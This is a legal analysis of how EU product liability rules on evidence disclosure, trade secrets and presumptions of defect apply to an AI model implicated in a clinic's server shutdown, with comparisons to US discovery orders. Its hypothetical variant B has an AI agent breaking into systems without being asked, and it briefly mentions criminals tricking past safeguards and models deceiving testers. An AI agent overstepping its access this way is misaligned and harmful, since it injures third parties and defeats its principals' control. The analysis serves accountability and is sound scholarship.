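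Data protection law does not bar disclosure of items 7 and 8 outright. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), a dispute over a building company's staff register, the Court of Justice held that a court deciding on disclosure must weigh the interests of the people whose data the document contains. That court should also consider whether disclosing less data, or replacing names with codes, would be enough. The customer's name in item 8 may be irrelevant even where the customer's instructions to the agent are essential.

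### Trade secrets and evidence the claimant cannot see

Prompts, tools and training methods that bring out a model's dangerous abilities can also improve its ordinary performance, so a developer has good reason to hide them from competitors. Under Article 9, a court must be able to protect trade secrets during and after the case. According to recital 45, the court should at least be able to limit how many people see a document or attend a hearing, or to give people redacted versions.

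Section 19 of the German government's bill applies the country's trade secrets act to protect disclosed material. The material only has to be a possible trade secret; the developer does not have to prove that it is one. The court can then classify it as confidential, which forbids everyone involved from using or revealing it outside the case, even after judgment. If necessary, the court can restrict access to documents and hearings to a few reliable people, but it must admit at least one natural person from each side, together with that side's lawyers or other representatives.

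DIHK considers this protection too weak. A court can punish a breach with a fine of up to €100,000 or up to six months' detention, and many secrets are worth more than the maximum fine. The chamber also fears that claimants will use disclosure for fishing expeditions, and that competitors may secretly use an injured claimant to see a company's designs. It expects that companies will document development and testing much more thoroughly, because a record of a failed or abandoned test could count against a company that cannot show what it changed afterwards.

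The fear of fishing expeditions has some basis, since nobody yet knows how strictly courts will apply the plausibility test. But the German federal government estimates that disclosure will cost companies only about €26,000 a year in total and the courts of the German states about €35,000. Those amounts would cover almost no cases about AI models, since a single dispute over expert access could cost more than the annual total for companies.

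The worry that claimants are disguised competitors applies less well to AI. A patient is unlikely to build a rival model after reading the developer's prompts. The patient's expert poses a greater risk, because the people most qualified to judge an elicitation test often work for AI companies or advise them. A court could ask experts about their clients before admitting them, and temporarily bar them from certain work for competitors.

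Wagner wants to go further and create an in camera procedure, in which only the court and neutral people such as court-appointed experts would see the secret material. The claimant, and possibly the claimant's lawyers, would not. He accepts that this restricts the claimant's right to be heard, but argues that it helps claimants enforce their rights while protecting a company forced to reveal its secrets. The EU's trade secrets directive requires that at least one person from each side have access, but he points out that this rule binds member states only in disputes about the misuse of trade secrets. Germany could therefore choose differently for product liability. He calls the reform urgent, though he did not expect the legislature to attempt it in this act. According to DIHK, similar rules already allow a French court to restrict a document to the judge or an expert, and an Austrian court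 to order disclosure to its own expert alone.

DIHK also finds support in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right under data protection law to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not suffice. If the credit agency believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much the customer could see. The Court also held that an Austrian rule generally denying access to trade secrets was incompatible with EU law.

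The chamber infers that German courts need a way to examine secret evidence privately. The judgment supports private examination when a court is deciding what to disclose, but it does not establish that the court may then decide the claim using evidence the claimant has never seen, which is the more controversial part of Wagner's proposal. Because the judgment also rejected a general exclusion for trade secrets, it is at least as useful to claimants as to companies.

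Disputes over elicitation show the main weakness of a procedure limited to neutral experts. The question is often what else the developer could have tried. The patient's expert has a strong incentive to find an overlooked tool or a badly written prompt, which a neutral expert may miss without hearing that criticism. It would be better to give the patient's expert access to the evidence under a duty of secrecy, and to reserve evidence for the court's expert only where a leak could do serious damage. Even then, the patient should receive a summary detailed enough to respond to.

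Experts and the public can end up with different evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but must largely trust its judgement of that evidence. A patient excluded from the decisive part of a court trial would also have to trust others' judgement of evidence they could not see, with much more at stake.

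### Legal privilege and dangerous test results

Under Recital 42, courts should also protect information covered by legal professional privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. The directive does not define the privilege, and its scope differs between countries. Wagner wants Germany's code of civil procedure to include both a general right to disclosure and protection modelled on the American attorney-client privilege.

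A developer might try to use the privilege by having its lawyers commission the capability tests, but an American case about a data breach suggests that this would often fail. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. By the same reasoning, a developer that tests every model before release could not make an ordinary test privileged by sending the report through its lawyers. A test that lawyers design after the injury to prepare for trial would have much stronger protection.

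The claimant's tests can be privileged too. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in California, lawyers for a group of authors had tested ChatGPT before suing, and OpenAI demanded the prompts and results, including those that did not help the authors. A magistrate judge ordered the lawyers to disclose them, but in August 2024 the district judge limited the order to the prompts and account settings behind the results quoted in the complaint, because the lawyers' choice of prompts revealed their thinking. If a European court took the same view and the patient's lawyers had directed the tests, the developer in the clinic example might never see the outside team's failed attempts. That would be a problem, because nobody can assess a 45% success rate without knowing what the testers left out.

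Some test results are dangerous to disclose. A transcript of a successful intrusion may contain a working attack on software that hospitals still use, and a test concerning biological weapons may contain usable instructions. The directive's specific confidentiality measures apply to trade secrets, whose legal definition requires commercial value, so a dangerous transcript may not qualify. The general duty to consider third parties' interests offers partial protection, and recital 45 refers to potential harm to third parties when courts choose protective measures. German courts can also exclude the public from a hearing to prevent a danger to state security or public order, but of those two grounds, only state security allows them to order the people present to keep the information secret.

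In most cases the patient can avoid the problem by requesting only scores, settings, attempt counts and internal decisions, which show how thorough a test was without revealing an attack. If an expert needs to know whether a transcript records a real success, they can read it on a secure computer and report only the answer. The developer should have to identify the dangerous passages and explain the danger, since otherwise it could label the whole elicitation record hazardous and disclose nothing.

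### Orders against AI developers in the United States

American courts have already ordered AI developers to disclose huge amounts of data. The best-known orders come from copyright cases and concern users' conversations with models.

In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the *New York Times* and other news publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it had kept, and the publishers accepted that number. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

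Privacy concerns affected the form of disclosure but did not prevent it. The judges relied on the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting who could use the data. Conversations that seemed irrelevant still mattered because they could help OpenAI show that most uses of ChatGPT did not compete with newspapers. Judge Stein also rejected the idea that a court must choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. OpenAI's argument might be stronger in Europe, where Article 9 restricts disclosure to what is necessary and a search by a neutral expert could be enough.

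In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers wanted to know how often people used Claude to obtain song lyrics. The parties disagreed about how many records they needed to measure something that rarely happens. Anthropic's data scientist cited an article to support her calculation, but Claude had put the wrong title and authors in the citation, and Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck that part of the statement. In May 2025, the judge ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts with their answers. OpenAI later argued that this was a poor precedent for its own case, since a full conversation can reveal far more about a person than a single exchange.

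Samples need to be so large because small ones are likely to miss rare events. If an event occurs in a fraction *r* of exchanges, a random sample of *n* exchanges misses it with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. If the event occurs once in a million exchanges, a sample of five million would contain about five examples and have less than a 1% chance of containing none. If it occurs once in ten million, the same sample would have about a 61% chance of containing none. A sample of 20 million would reduce that chance to about 14%.

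Sampling could help the patient in variant A show how often the model's safeguards failed. It would be almost useless for finding the criminal's own conversation, which the developer should look up directly. It would also be unnecessary for the original capability test. If the developer used 100 tasks with five attempts each, there are only 500 transcripts, probably with no personal data. The arguments about scale and privacy that dominated the New York case would then be weak, and the developer would have to object on grounds of secrecy or danger instead.

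In the New York litigation, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data under supervision on two virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. In November 2024, search data stored on one of them was lost, and the experts had to repeat part of their work. The publishers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased the data, while OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested. A court that lets an expert test a model on the developer's computers should therefore require an independent copy of the prompts, settings and results.

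Injury cases provide much less guidance on test records. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week. An order for those test records would be the closest American parallel to the clinic request, but as of early 2026 no such order against a chatbot maker had been widely reported.

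Claimants who seek a company's records can expect requests for their own. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the family in the *Raine* case for a list of people who attended their son's memorial service, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. A defendant may have a legitimate need to investigate other causes of a death, but an injured person's records can be far more intimate than a test log. Article 9 would require a European court to apply the same limits of necessity and proportionality to the developer's request as to the patient's.

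## Three situations in which EU courts presume a defect

A developer that defies a disclosure order in an EU product liability case may find that the court treats its model as defective. In Article 10(2) of the directive, the European Parliament and Council list three situations in which a court must presume a defect:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9(1);
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement whose purpose is to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered; or
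- an obvious malfunction of the product caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

Any one of these situations is enough for a court to presume a defect, though the developer may rebut the presumption. The presumption covers only the defect, so the patient in the clinic example must still prove the injury and the causal link, although Article 10(3) contains a separate presumption of causation. The patient must also prove the facts that trigger a presumption to the national standard of proof, which in Germany is near-certainty.

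### Failure to disclose evidence

If the patient has met the conditions for disclosure and the developer does not disclose the required evidence, the court must presume a defect. The patient need not show what the missing documents contain, or that the developer hid them on purpose. Recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to obey the duty to disclose. Ignoring a letter before the lawsuit is not enough to trigger the presumption.

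Partial disclosure probably counts as a failure if the missing part matters. Suppose the developer hands over the report behind its 3% score but withholds an informal trial that reached 40%. It has failed to disclose relevant evidence on any ordinary reading of those words, and companies would have little reason to disclose damaging evidence if they could avoid the presumption by producing only harmless files. But a court is unlikely to presume a defect because one of 500 transcripts is missing. A sensible test is whether the court's order covers the missing item and the item could affect the court's decision on the defect. Court-approved redactions should not count as failures.

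Some developers may instead disclose too much. *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), an article from the French practice of the law firm CMS, predicts that the presumption will tempt manufacturers to disclose so much evidence that it could overwhelm the claimant. CMS expects legislators to reply that courts can demand evidence in an accessible form. But that power is in Article 9(6), and the presumption refers only to Article 9(1). A developer that delivers everything in an unreadable format could argue that it has not broken any duty that triggers the presumption. The patient would answer that Article 9(1) makes disclosure "subject to the conditions set out in this Article", which include the rule on presentation.

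A developer that truthfully answers that nobody ran a stronger test does not trigger the presumption, because a result that does not exist cannot be at its disposal. If it ran only the five-attempt test and discloses that test fully, it has complied, even if any competent team would have used tools and fifty attempts. The presumption therefore applies to a developer that tested well and hid the result, but not to one that hardly tested. The directive has no specific rule for a developer that deleted stronger results, so in that case the patient must rely on national law.

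The court also has to decide whether to believe a defendant who says it has no relevant evidence to disclose. CMS calls it tricky to distinguish a claim that fails for lack of proof from one in which the defendant has withheld relevant evidence. The directive does not specify who must prove that a document exists. Since the presumption helps the patient, the patient will probably have to give the court a concrete reason to believe the document exists, such as an invoice for computing time or a former employee's statement.

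The AI Act requires developers of very powerful models to conduct and document certain tests. A developer of such a model that denies any records exist may therefore be admitting that it breached this duty.

### Breach of a mandatory safety requirement

A simple example of a breached safety requirement is a case in which a child gets lead poisoning after playing with a toy that contains more lead than EU law allows. The limit is mandatory, the toy itself exceeds it, and lawmakers set it to prevent such poisoning. Once the parents prove the lead content, the court presumes that the toy is defective.

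For a poorly tested AI model, the obvious candidate is Article 55(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously) to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Article 55 does not cover models without such risks, even if they were poorly tested.

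The duty is mandatory and has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent those requests three weeks later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the start date for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe reads the amendment the same way in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. However, models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a substantial update brings one of these under the new liability rules early in 2027, the testing duty may not yet have applied in the patient's case.

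It is doubtful that Article 55(1)(a) is a product safety requirement. The presumption applies when "the product does not comply", whereas Article 55(1)(a) regulates the provider's conduct. It does not limit how good a model may be at intrusion. It also does not make adequate testing a condition of sale, the way EU law does for many medical devices.

The patient's best reply is that recital 46 treats a product as non-compliant if it lacks legally required means of logging its operation. A missing log does not itself injure anyone, so a requirement can apparently count even if it does not make the product directly safer. But the recital concerns the product's equipment, and a model's features are the same whether its developer ran it on each task five times or fifty.

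The patient has a better argument about the requirement's purpose. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on public health and safety, and the Commission's code of practice names cyber offence as a systemic risk. The developer will object that Article 55 deals with harm to society and not with one patient at one clinic, but Article 10(2)(b) requires only that the rule protect against the risk of the damage suffered, not that lawmakers wanted to give this group of claimants a right to sue.

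*Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21, 2023), a case about emissions software in diesel cars, offers the patient some support. The Court of Justice held that EU vehicle approval rules protect individual buyers as well as the public. But the Court relied partly on the certificate of conformity that comes with each car, and a clinic's patients receive nothing similar for an AI model. The patient could well win the argument about the purpose of Article 55(1)(a) and still lose because the provision regulates conduct. No court has ruled on either point.

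### What the voluntary code can prove

Even if a court accepts Article 55(1)(a) as a safety requirement, the patient must prove that the developer breached it. The article does not define state-of-the-art elicitation, but the Commission's code of practice gives some detail. Signatories undertake to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. The Future of Life Institute's examples are adjusting the computing power available during a test, rate limits, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work in steps).

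Breaching the code does not itself trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary and providers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The code is still useful evidence against both signatories and non-signatories. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, the code also informs the Commission's assessment of the alternatives that non-signatories choose. GovAI nevertheless finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks. A developer with an unusual cyber test would claim similar discretion.

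One passage in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is particularly awkward for the developer in the clinic example. Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A 3% success rate without any tools does little to rule out that risk. If the developer released the model in January 2027, it would also have to explain why it ignored the research AISI and Irregular published in March 2026 on the effect of larger budgets. If the experts remain evenly divided, though, the presumption does not apply.

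In variant B, the more relevant omission may be the failure to test whether the agent breaks into systems without being asked. The code's safety chapter also covers models, not AI systems, so it is of limited use against an app maker that turned another company's model into an agent.

The code will probably remain voluntary. The original Article 56(6) of the AI Act allowed the Commission to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU. The paragraph, as amended in 2026, omits this power and requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate.

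If the AI Office found that the developer had breached Article 55(1)(a), the Office's reasoning could become some of the patient's best evidence. But under recital 34 of the directive, a recall or other intervention by an authority does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

### Missing logs and the delayed high-risk rules

The logging example in recital 46 offers little help in the clinic case for now. The AI Act's logging requirement applies to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives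 generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

The model in the clinic example may not be high-risk, so the AI Act's logging rule may not help the patient. When the rule applies, it covers records of the system in operation, not transcripts of pre-release tests. A missing log could therefore help someone injured by a high-risk agent whose actions nobody can reconstruct, but it would not show that the developer's elicitation was weak.

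### When a breach is itself a defect

Wagner argues that two provisions of the directive contradict each other. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, so a product that breaches a safety rule is defective. Under Article 10(2)(b), a breach only creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer can rebut. Germany's government copied the contradiction into its bill. Wagner finds this understandable, because a national parliament that chose one reading might choose wrongly. He thinks the Court of Justice will have to resolve it.

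The choice matters if Article 55(1)(a) counts as a safety requirement. If a breach only creates a presumption, a developer with inadequate tests could still try to prove that its model was safe. If the breach is itself a defect, that evidence would be irrelevant, and a harmless model would be defective because its developer had tested it inadequately. Even then, the claimant might not win. Wagner notes that the purpose of the breached rule still matters under Article 7(1).

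The two articles could be reconciled by distinguishing the level of safety the law requires from duties that merely support it. A toy with too much lead lacks the required safety, so it would be defective under Article 7(1). A product without its required log, or a model without its required evaluation, may still be safe, so the breach would create only a presumption of defect. This reading would give each article a purpose and fit the logging example. But the wording does not require it, and Article 7(2)(f) complicates it by listing product safety requirements as only one of many circumstances a court must consider.

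### Obvious malfunction

Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. Requiring the claimant to prove a defect would be an unnecessary burden because nobody disputes that the bottle was defective. The claimant must still prove that the malfunction caused the damage. Article 10(2)(c) also covers malfunctions "under ordinary circumstances", which presumably includes products that nobody is using, such as a phone that catches fire on a bedside table.

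In variant A, the model may have worked exactly as its developer built it to. It carried out the criminal's instruction, just as a getaway car works properly when a robber drives it. The patient could argue that the safeguards malfunctioned, since their job was to refuse such requests. That argument is strongest if the criminal made a plain request and the model complied despite the developer's public assurance that it would refuse. It is weaker if the criminal needed weeks of trickery to get past the safeguards, because a skilled attacker can still defeat safeguards that work properly.

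Even if the safeguards had obviously failed, the claimant would face another obstacle. Recital 46 defines reasonably foreseeable use as the use the manufacturer intends, the ordinary use that the product's design determines, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a clinic falls outside the third category because it is unlawful, even though a developer can predict that criminals will try to use its model.

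The directive does not explain this limit, but it fits the purpose of the malfunction rule, which is to spare claimants from proving what is already plain. When someone deliberately uses a product to hurt another person, as in a stabbing with a kitchen knife, the injury is poor evidence that the product is defective.

The patient in variant A can still try to prove a defect without the presumption. Recital 31, which covers misuse in the general assessment of defects, does not mention lawfulness. The patient could argue that people are entitled to expect a publicly available model to refuse such requests.

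The malfunction rule works much better for variant B. Suppose a customer asked the agent to compare medical suppliers' prices, and it broke into the clinic's servers to read the clinic's invoices. The customer's use was lawful and intended, and hardly anyone would dispute that something went wrong. The patient needs the agent's task log and the clinic's server logs to show that the agent broke in unasked and caused the shutdown. The patient doesn't need evidence about elicitation, so it hardly matters for this presumption whether the correct score was 3% or 45%.

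The developer cannot defeat the presumption merely by showing that such break-ins are rare, since the presumption also covers exploding glass bottles, which are rare too. A warning that agents sometimes behave unpredictably would not be enough either, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The defendant's best argument is that the malfunction was not obvious. If the customer told the agent to get the prices by any means necessary, or gave it stolen passwords, the agent may have been following instructions. If experts have to study thousands of log entries to decide what happened, the malfunction is not as obvious as a bottle exploding.

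### Presuming that the defect caused the damage

Under Article 10(3), the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is shown to be defective and the damage is shown to be "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". For example, if a car with defective brakes runs into a wall, the driver would not have to prove that the brakes caused the crash.

A presumed defect probably counts as an established one under Article 10(3), because that is how presumptions ordinarily work and the article makes no exception. The point is slightly unclear, since a developer could argue that "established" requires actual proof and that courts therefore cannot base one presumption on another.

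When the court presumes a defect because documents are missing, it must treat the model as defective but may not know how it is defective, which makes it hard to decide what damage is typical of the defect. The patient should therefore specify the suspected defect from the start. In variant A, this would be safeguards that do not stop intrusion requests, and in variant B, a tendency to enter other people's systems without permission.

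According to recital 47, what is typical depends primarily on similar cases. None exist yet under the directive, and there is little history of AI agents injuring patients. The word "primarily" allows other evidence, such as expert opinion. The recital also refers to damage typically *caused* by the defect, which is stricter than the article's "consistent with". The article's wording prevails, so the patient can rely on it.

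The nearest comparison is ordinary cyberattacks on hospitals. In 2020, ransomware disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city. Prosecutors dropped a negligent homicide inquiry because they could not show that the delay had caused her death. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, King's College Hospital found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Injury is therefore a known result of such shutdowns, but a court may be more willing to call it typical for a patient who missed an urgent test than for one who was already gravely ill.

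Article 10(3) is unlikely to help the patient prove which model was involved, so in variant A the patient must still show that the criminal used this developer's product. Once that is shown, a clinic shutdown is the sort of damage to expect from safeguards that let intrusion requests through. The developer may still try to rebut the presumption by showing that a rival's model would have served the criminal just as well.

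Later claimants should find the defect easier to prove, because under recital 30 a court can find a product defective without separate proof if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Customers of a hosted model often use exactly the same version, so the argument for treating their products alike may be even stronger than for two devices from one assembly line. The developer could still reply that settings, tools or safeguards differed between customers.

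### The presumptions in the clinic example

The table assumes that the developer released a model with systemic risk in January 2027.

| Presumption | What the patient must show | Variant A: a criminal uses the model | Variant B: the agent breaks in unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, from failure to disclose | A plausible claim, and relevant evidence that the developer has but does not disclose | Applies if the developer withholds stronger tests or the criminal's account logs, but not if it truthfully says it ran no stronger test | Applies if the developer withholds the task log or earlier tests for unrequested break-ins |
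| Defect, from breach of a safety requirement | A breach of a mandatory product safety rule that protects against this kind of damage | Doubtful, because Article 55(1)(a) regulates the provider's conduct; the code can help show that the test was weak | Doubtful for the same reason; the patient would also need to show poor testing of the agent's behaviour, not just its skill |
| Defect, from obvious malfunction | A malfunction that nobody could seriously dispute, and that it caused the damage | Unlikely, because the model followed instructions and the criminal's use was unlawful | Strong if the task was lawful and the log clearly shows an unrequested break-in |
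| Causation, under Article 10(3) | A defect, and damage typically consistent with it | Possible once the patient proves that the criminal used this model | More promising, but the court must accept that the injury is typical of such a break-in |

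## The EU presumption for technically complex cases and how a developer rebuts it

Suppose the developer in the clinic example discloses everything it holds, has breached no product safety rule, and denies that the model obviously malfunctioned. The patient can still turn to Article 10(4) of the directive. There, the European Parliament and Council require a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if, "despite the disclosure of evidence":

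- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the fact, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity; and
- the claimant shows that the fact is likely.

The court must apply the presumption once the claimant meets both conditions, although it has plenty of room for judgement in deciding whether each is met. Because the provision refers to disclosure, a patient who never asked for the elicitation record will struggle to persuade a court that proof was too difficult to obtain.

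The Commission's 2022 proposal would also have required the claimant to show that the product contributed to the damage. The final text omits this requirement, which could help the patient in variant A, who may be unable to prove that the criminal used this model. If recovered fragments of a chat make that likely, the patient can ask the court to presume the whole causal link. The developer would answer that the evidence is missing because the criminal covered their tracks, which has nothing to do with technology. The patient's argument isn't hopeless, because the words "in particular" suggest that other kinds of difficulty can count, but the directive gives no example of them.

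### When proof is excessively difficult

Under Recital 48 of the directive, a case can be complex because of the product (such as an innovative medical device), the technology (such as machine learning), the data the claimant would have to analyse, or the causal link. A causal link is complex, for example, if the claimant could prove it only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but need not prove it. Nor does the patient have to explain the model's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. Without that rule, a patient might need an expert just to explain why the case was too difficult to prove.

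However, machine learning is only one factor, and courts decide case by case. A developer can plausibly argue that many elicitation disputes are not excessively difficult, because an expert can settle them by running the model. In variant A, a neutral expert with access to the right version can enter the criminal's requests and see whether the safeguards refuse them, without anyone having to explain the model's internal calculations. A developer that offers this access early weakens the patient's case for the presumption.

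Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, disputes the premise behind easing the burden of proof for AI. Writing about the draft directive, she argues that the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs is known and deterministic, and that calling such systems unexplainable understates how much control people have over them. She thinks the main difficulty is that harm often results from the conduct of many people. That fits variant A, where the developer, the criminal and the clinic's security staff may all have contributed.

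Her argument is less convincing for variant B. Developers usually run models with some randomness, so the same instruction can produce different actions. An agent also reacts to websites and files that may have changed since the original run. An expert could repeat the customer's task a thousand times without reproducing the run that shut down the clinic.

Cost may also count as an excessive difficulty. The neutral expert's tests would cost roughly $50,000 in computing alone, and a patient with an injury worth €20,000 could reasonably argue that this makes the claim excessively difficult to prove. The directive does not mention cost, but a right to compensation has little value if proving the claim costs more than the compensation. The same reasoning could help a patient if the developer has deleted the relevant model version, since no expert can then test it.

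The presumption probably cannot settle what level of safety people are entitled to expect, because that is largely a legal judgement. If both sides agree that the safeguards stop 95% of intrusion requests but dispute whether that is enough, the patient has nothing technically difficult to prove, and the court has to decide the question itself.

### What "likely" means

The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. According to Recital 48, the usual national standard "often calls for a high degree of probability", which would undermine the right to compensation in complex cases. "Likely" must therefore be lower than the near-certainty that German courts say they require. The natural reading is "more likely than not", or over 50%.

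That reading has an odd result in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities. An Irish patient who shows that a defect is likely has already proved it and gains nothing from the presumption. Reading "likely" as something below 50%, such as a serious possibility, would avoid this. But the recital addresses high national standards of proof, a problem that doesn't arise in Ireland. The Court of Justice normally gives a term in EU law a single meaning unless the law refers to national definitions, and Article 10(4) doesn't. The threshold will therefore probably be the same across the EU, so the presumption will help claimants a great deal in Germany but very little in Ireland.

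Suppose the national standard of proof is 90% and "likely" means over 50%. After hearing all the evidence in variant B, the court is 60% convinced that the agent was defective. Under the ordinary standard, the patient loses. If the patient faced excessive difficulties, the court can presume the defect, and the developer loses on that point unless it rebuts the presumption.

How much the developer must then prove depends on when the court assesses how likely a defect is. If the court does so at the end, on all the evidence from both sides, the developer only has to bring the court's confidence in a defect down to 50%. Alternatively, the court could assess the patient's evidence first and then require the developer to prove that there was no defect. The last column of the table assumes that the patient's own evidence made a defect 60% likely. If the 90% standard applies to the developer too,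 it must bring that figure down to 10%.

| Court's final confidence in a defect | Ordinary 90% standard | Article 10(4), assessed on all the evidence | Article 10(4), assessed in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Patient wins on defect | Patient wins on defect | Patient wins on defect |
| 60% | Developer wins | Patient wins on defect | Patient wins on defect |
| 30% | Developer wins | Developer wins | Patient wins on defect, because the court is only 70% sure there is none |
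| 5% | Developer wins | Developer wins | Developer wins |

The wording favours assessing all the evidence together. Article 10(4) requires courts to take account of "all the relevant circumstances", and recital 48 states the aim of avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof. On this reading, the presumption amounts to a lower standard of proof. However, Article 10(5) gives the defendant the right to rebut this presumption along with the others, and that right adds nothing here if any evidence strong enough to disprove a defect has already made the defect unlikely. German courts, which are used to statutory presumptions that the opponent must fully disprove, may prefer to treat rebuttal as a separate second stage. Until the Court of Justice decides, a developer would be wise to prepare for this stricter two-stage approach.

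The gap between 60% and 90% may also be smaller in practice, because the Swiss judges and clerks Schweizer surveyed applied a much lower threshold than the one they stated.

A court may presume both defect and causation in the same case, which compounds the uncertainty. If it is 60% convinced of a defect, and 60% convinced that such a defect would have caused the injury, the chance that both are true is only 36%. The developer could have to pay even though its product probably did not injure the patient. This problem isn't new, because courts everywhere assess the elements of a claim one by one. It is much smaller if the court is 90% convinced on each point, since the chance that both are true is then 81%.

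### The vaccine and pacemaker cases

Article 10(4) addresses a problem that the Court of Justice had already faced in a vaccine case under the 1985 directive. Between late 1998 and mid-1999, a Frenchman known as Mr W received a hepatitis B vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and his family sued in 2006, and he died in 2011. They relied on the short interval between the injections and his first symptoms, his previous good health, and his lack of a family history of the disease.

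French courts drew different conclusions from this evidence. According to the Advocate General's opinion in *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur MSD*, a court in Nanterre found for the family. The appeal court in Versailles accepted a presumption that the vaccine had caused the illness but found too little evidence that the vaccine was defective. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling. The appeal court in Paris then rejected causation because no scientific consensus supported a link between the vaccine and the disease.

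The Cour de cassation then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether circumstantial evidence could be enough. *Where there is a lack of scientific consensus* (2017), the Court's summary of its judgment in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), states that a national court may infer a defect and a causal link from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence, even when medical research neither confirms nor rules out the link. A defect must be the most plausible explanation for the damage after the court has considered the producer's evidence. The burden of proof stays with the victim, and neither legislatures nor courts may treat predetermined facts as automatic proof of causation.

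Article 10(4) helps claimants more than *Sanofi Pasteur* did, because it requires national courts to presume a fact that the judgment only allowed them to infer. The EU legislature could do this despite the Court's ban on automatic proof because the ban protected the old directive's rule on the burden of proof, and the new directive sets its own rule.

The judgment also suggests what evidence could establish likelihood in variant B. The patient might show that the clinic's systems had run normally for years, that they failed within minutes of the agent's first command, and that other customers had reported similar break-ins. Timing alone would be much weaker evidence. If enough people use a model and enough hospitals are attacked, some attacks will closely follow somebody's use of the model by chance. Vaccines raise the same problem, because in a mass campaign some people will fall ill soon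 after an injection whatever it contains.

In a pacemaker case, the claimants could not show that any particular device was faulty. In 2005, a German importer warned doctors that a sealing component might gradually degrade and drain the battery early (Reuters, *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery*, 2015). It recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Health insurers later sought to recover their costs from the company. By then the patients' original pacemakers had been destroyed, and Courthouse News reported that nobody had tested them first.

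In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), the European Court of Justice (2015) held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective. The insurers did not have to show that the individual devices had the fault. The manufacturer also had to pay for replacement operations necessary to restore the expected level of safety.

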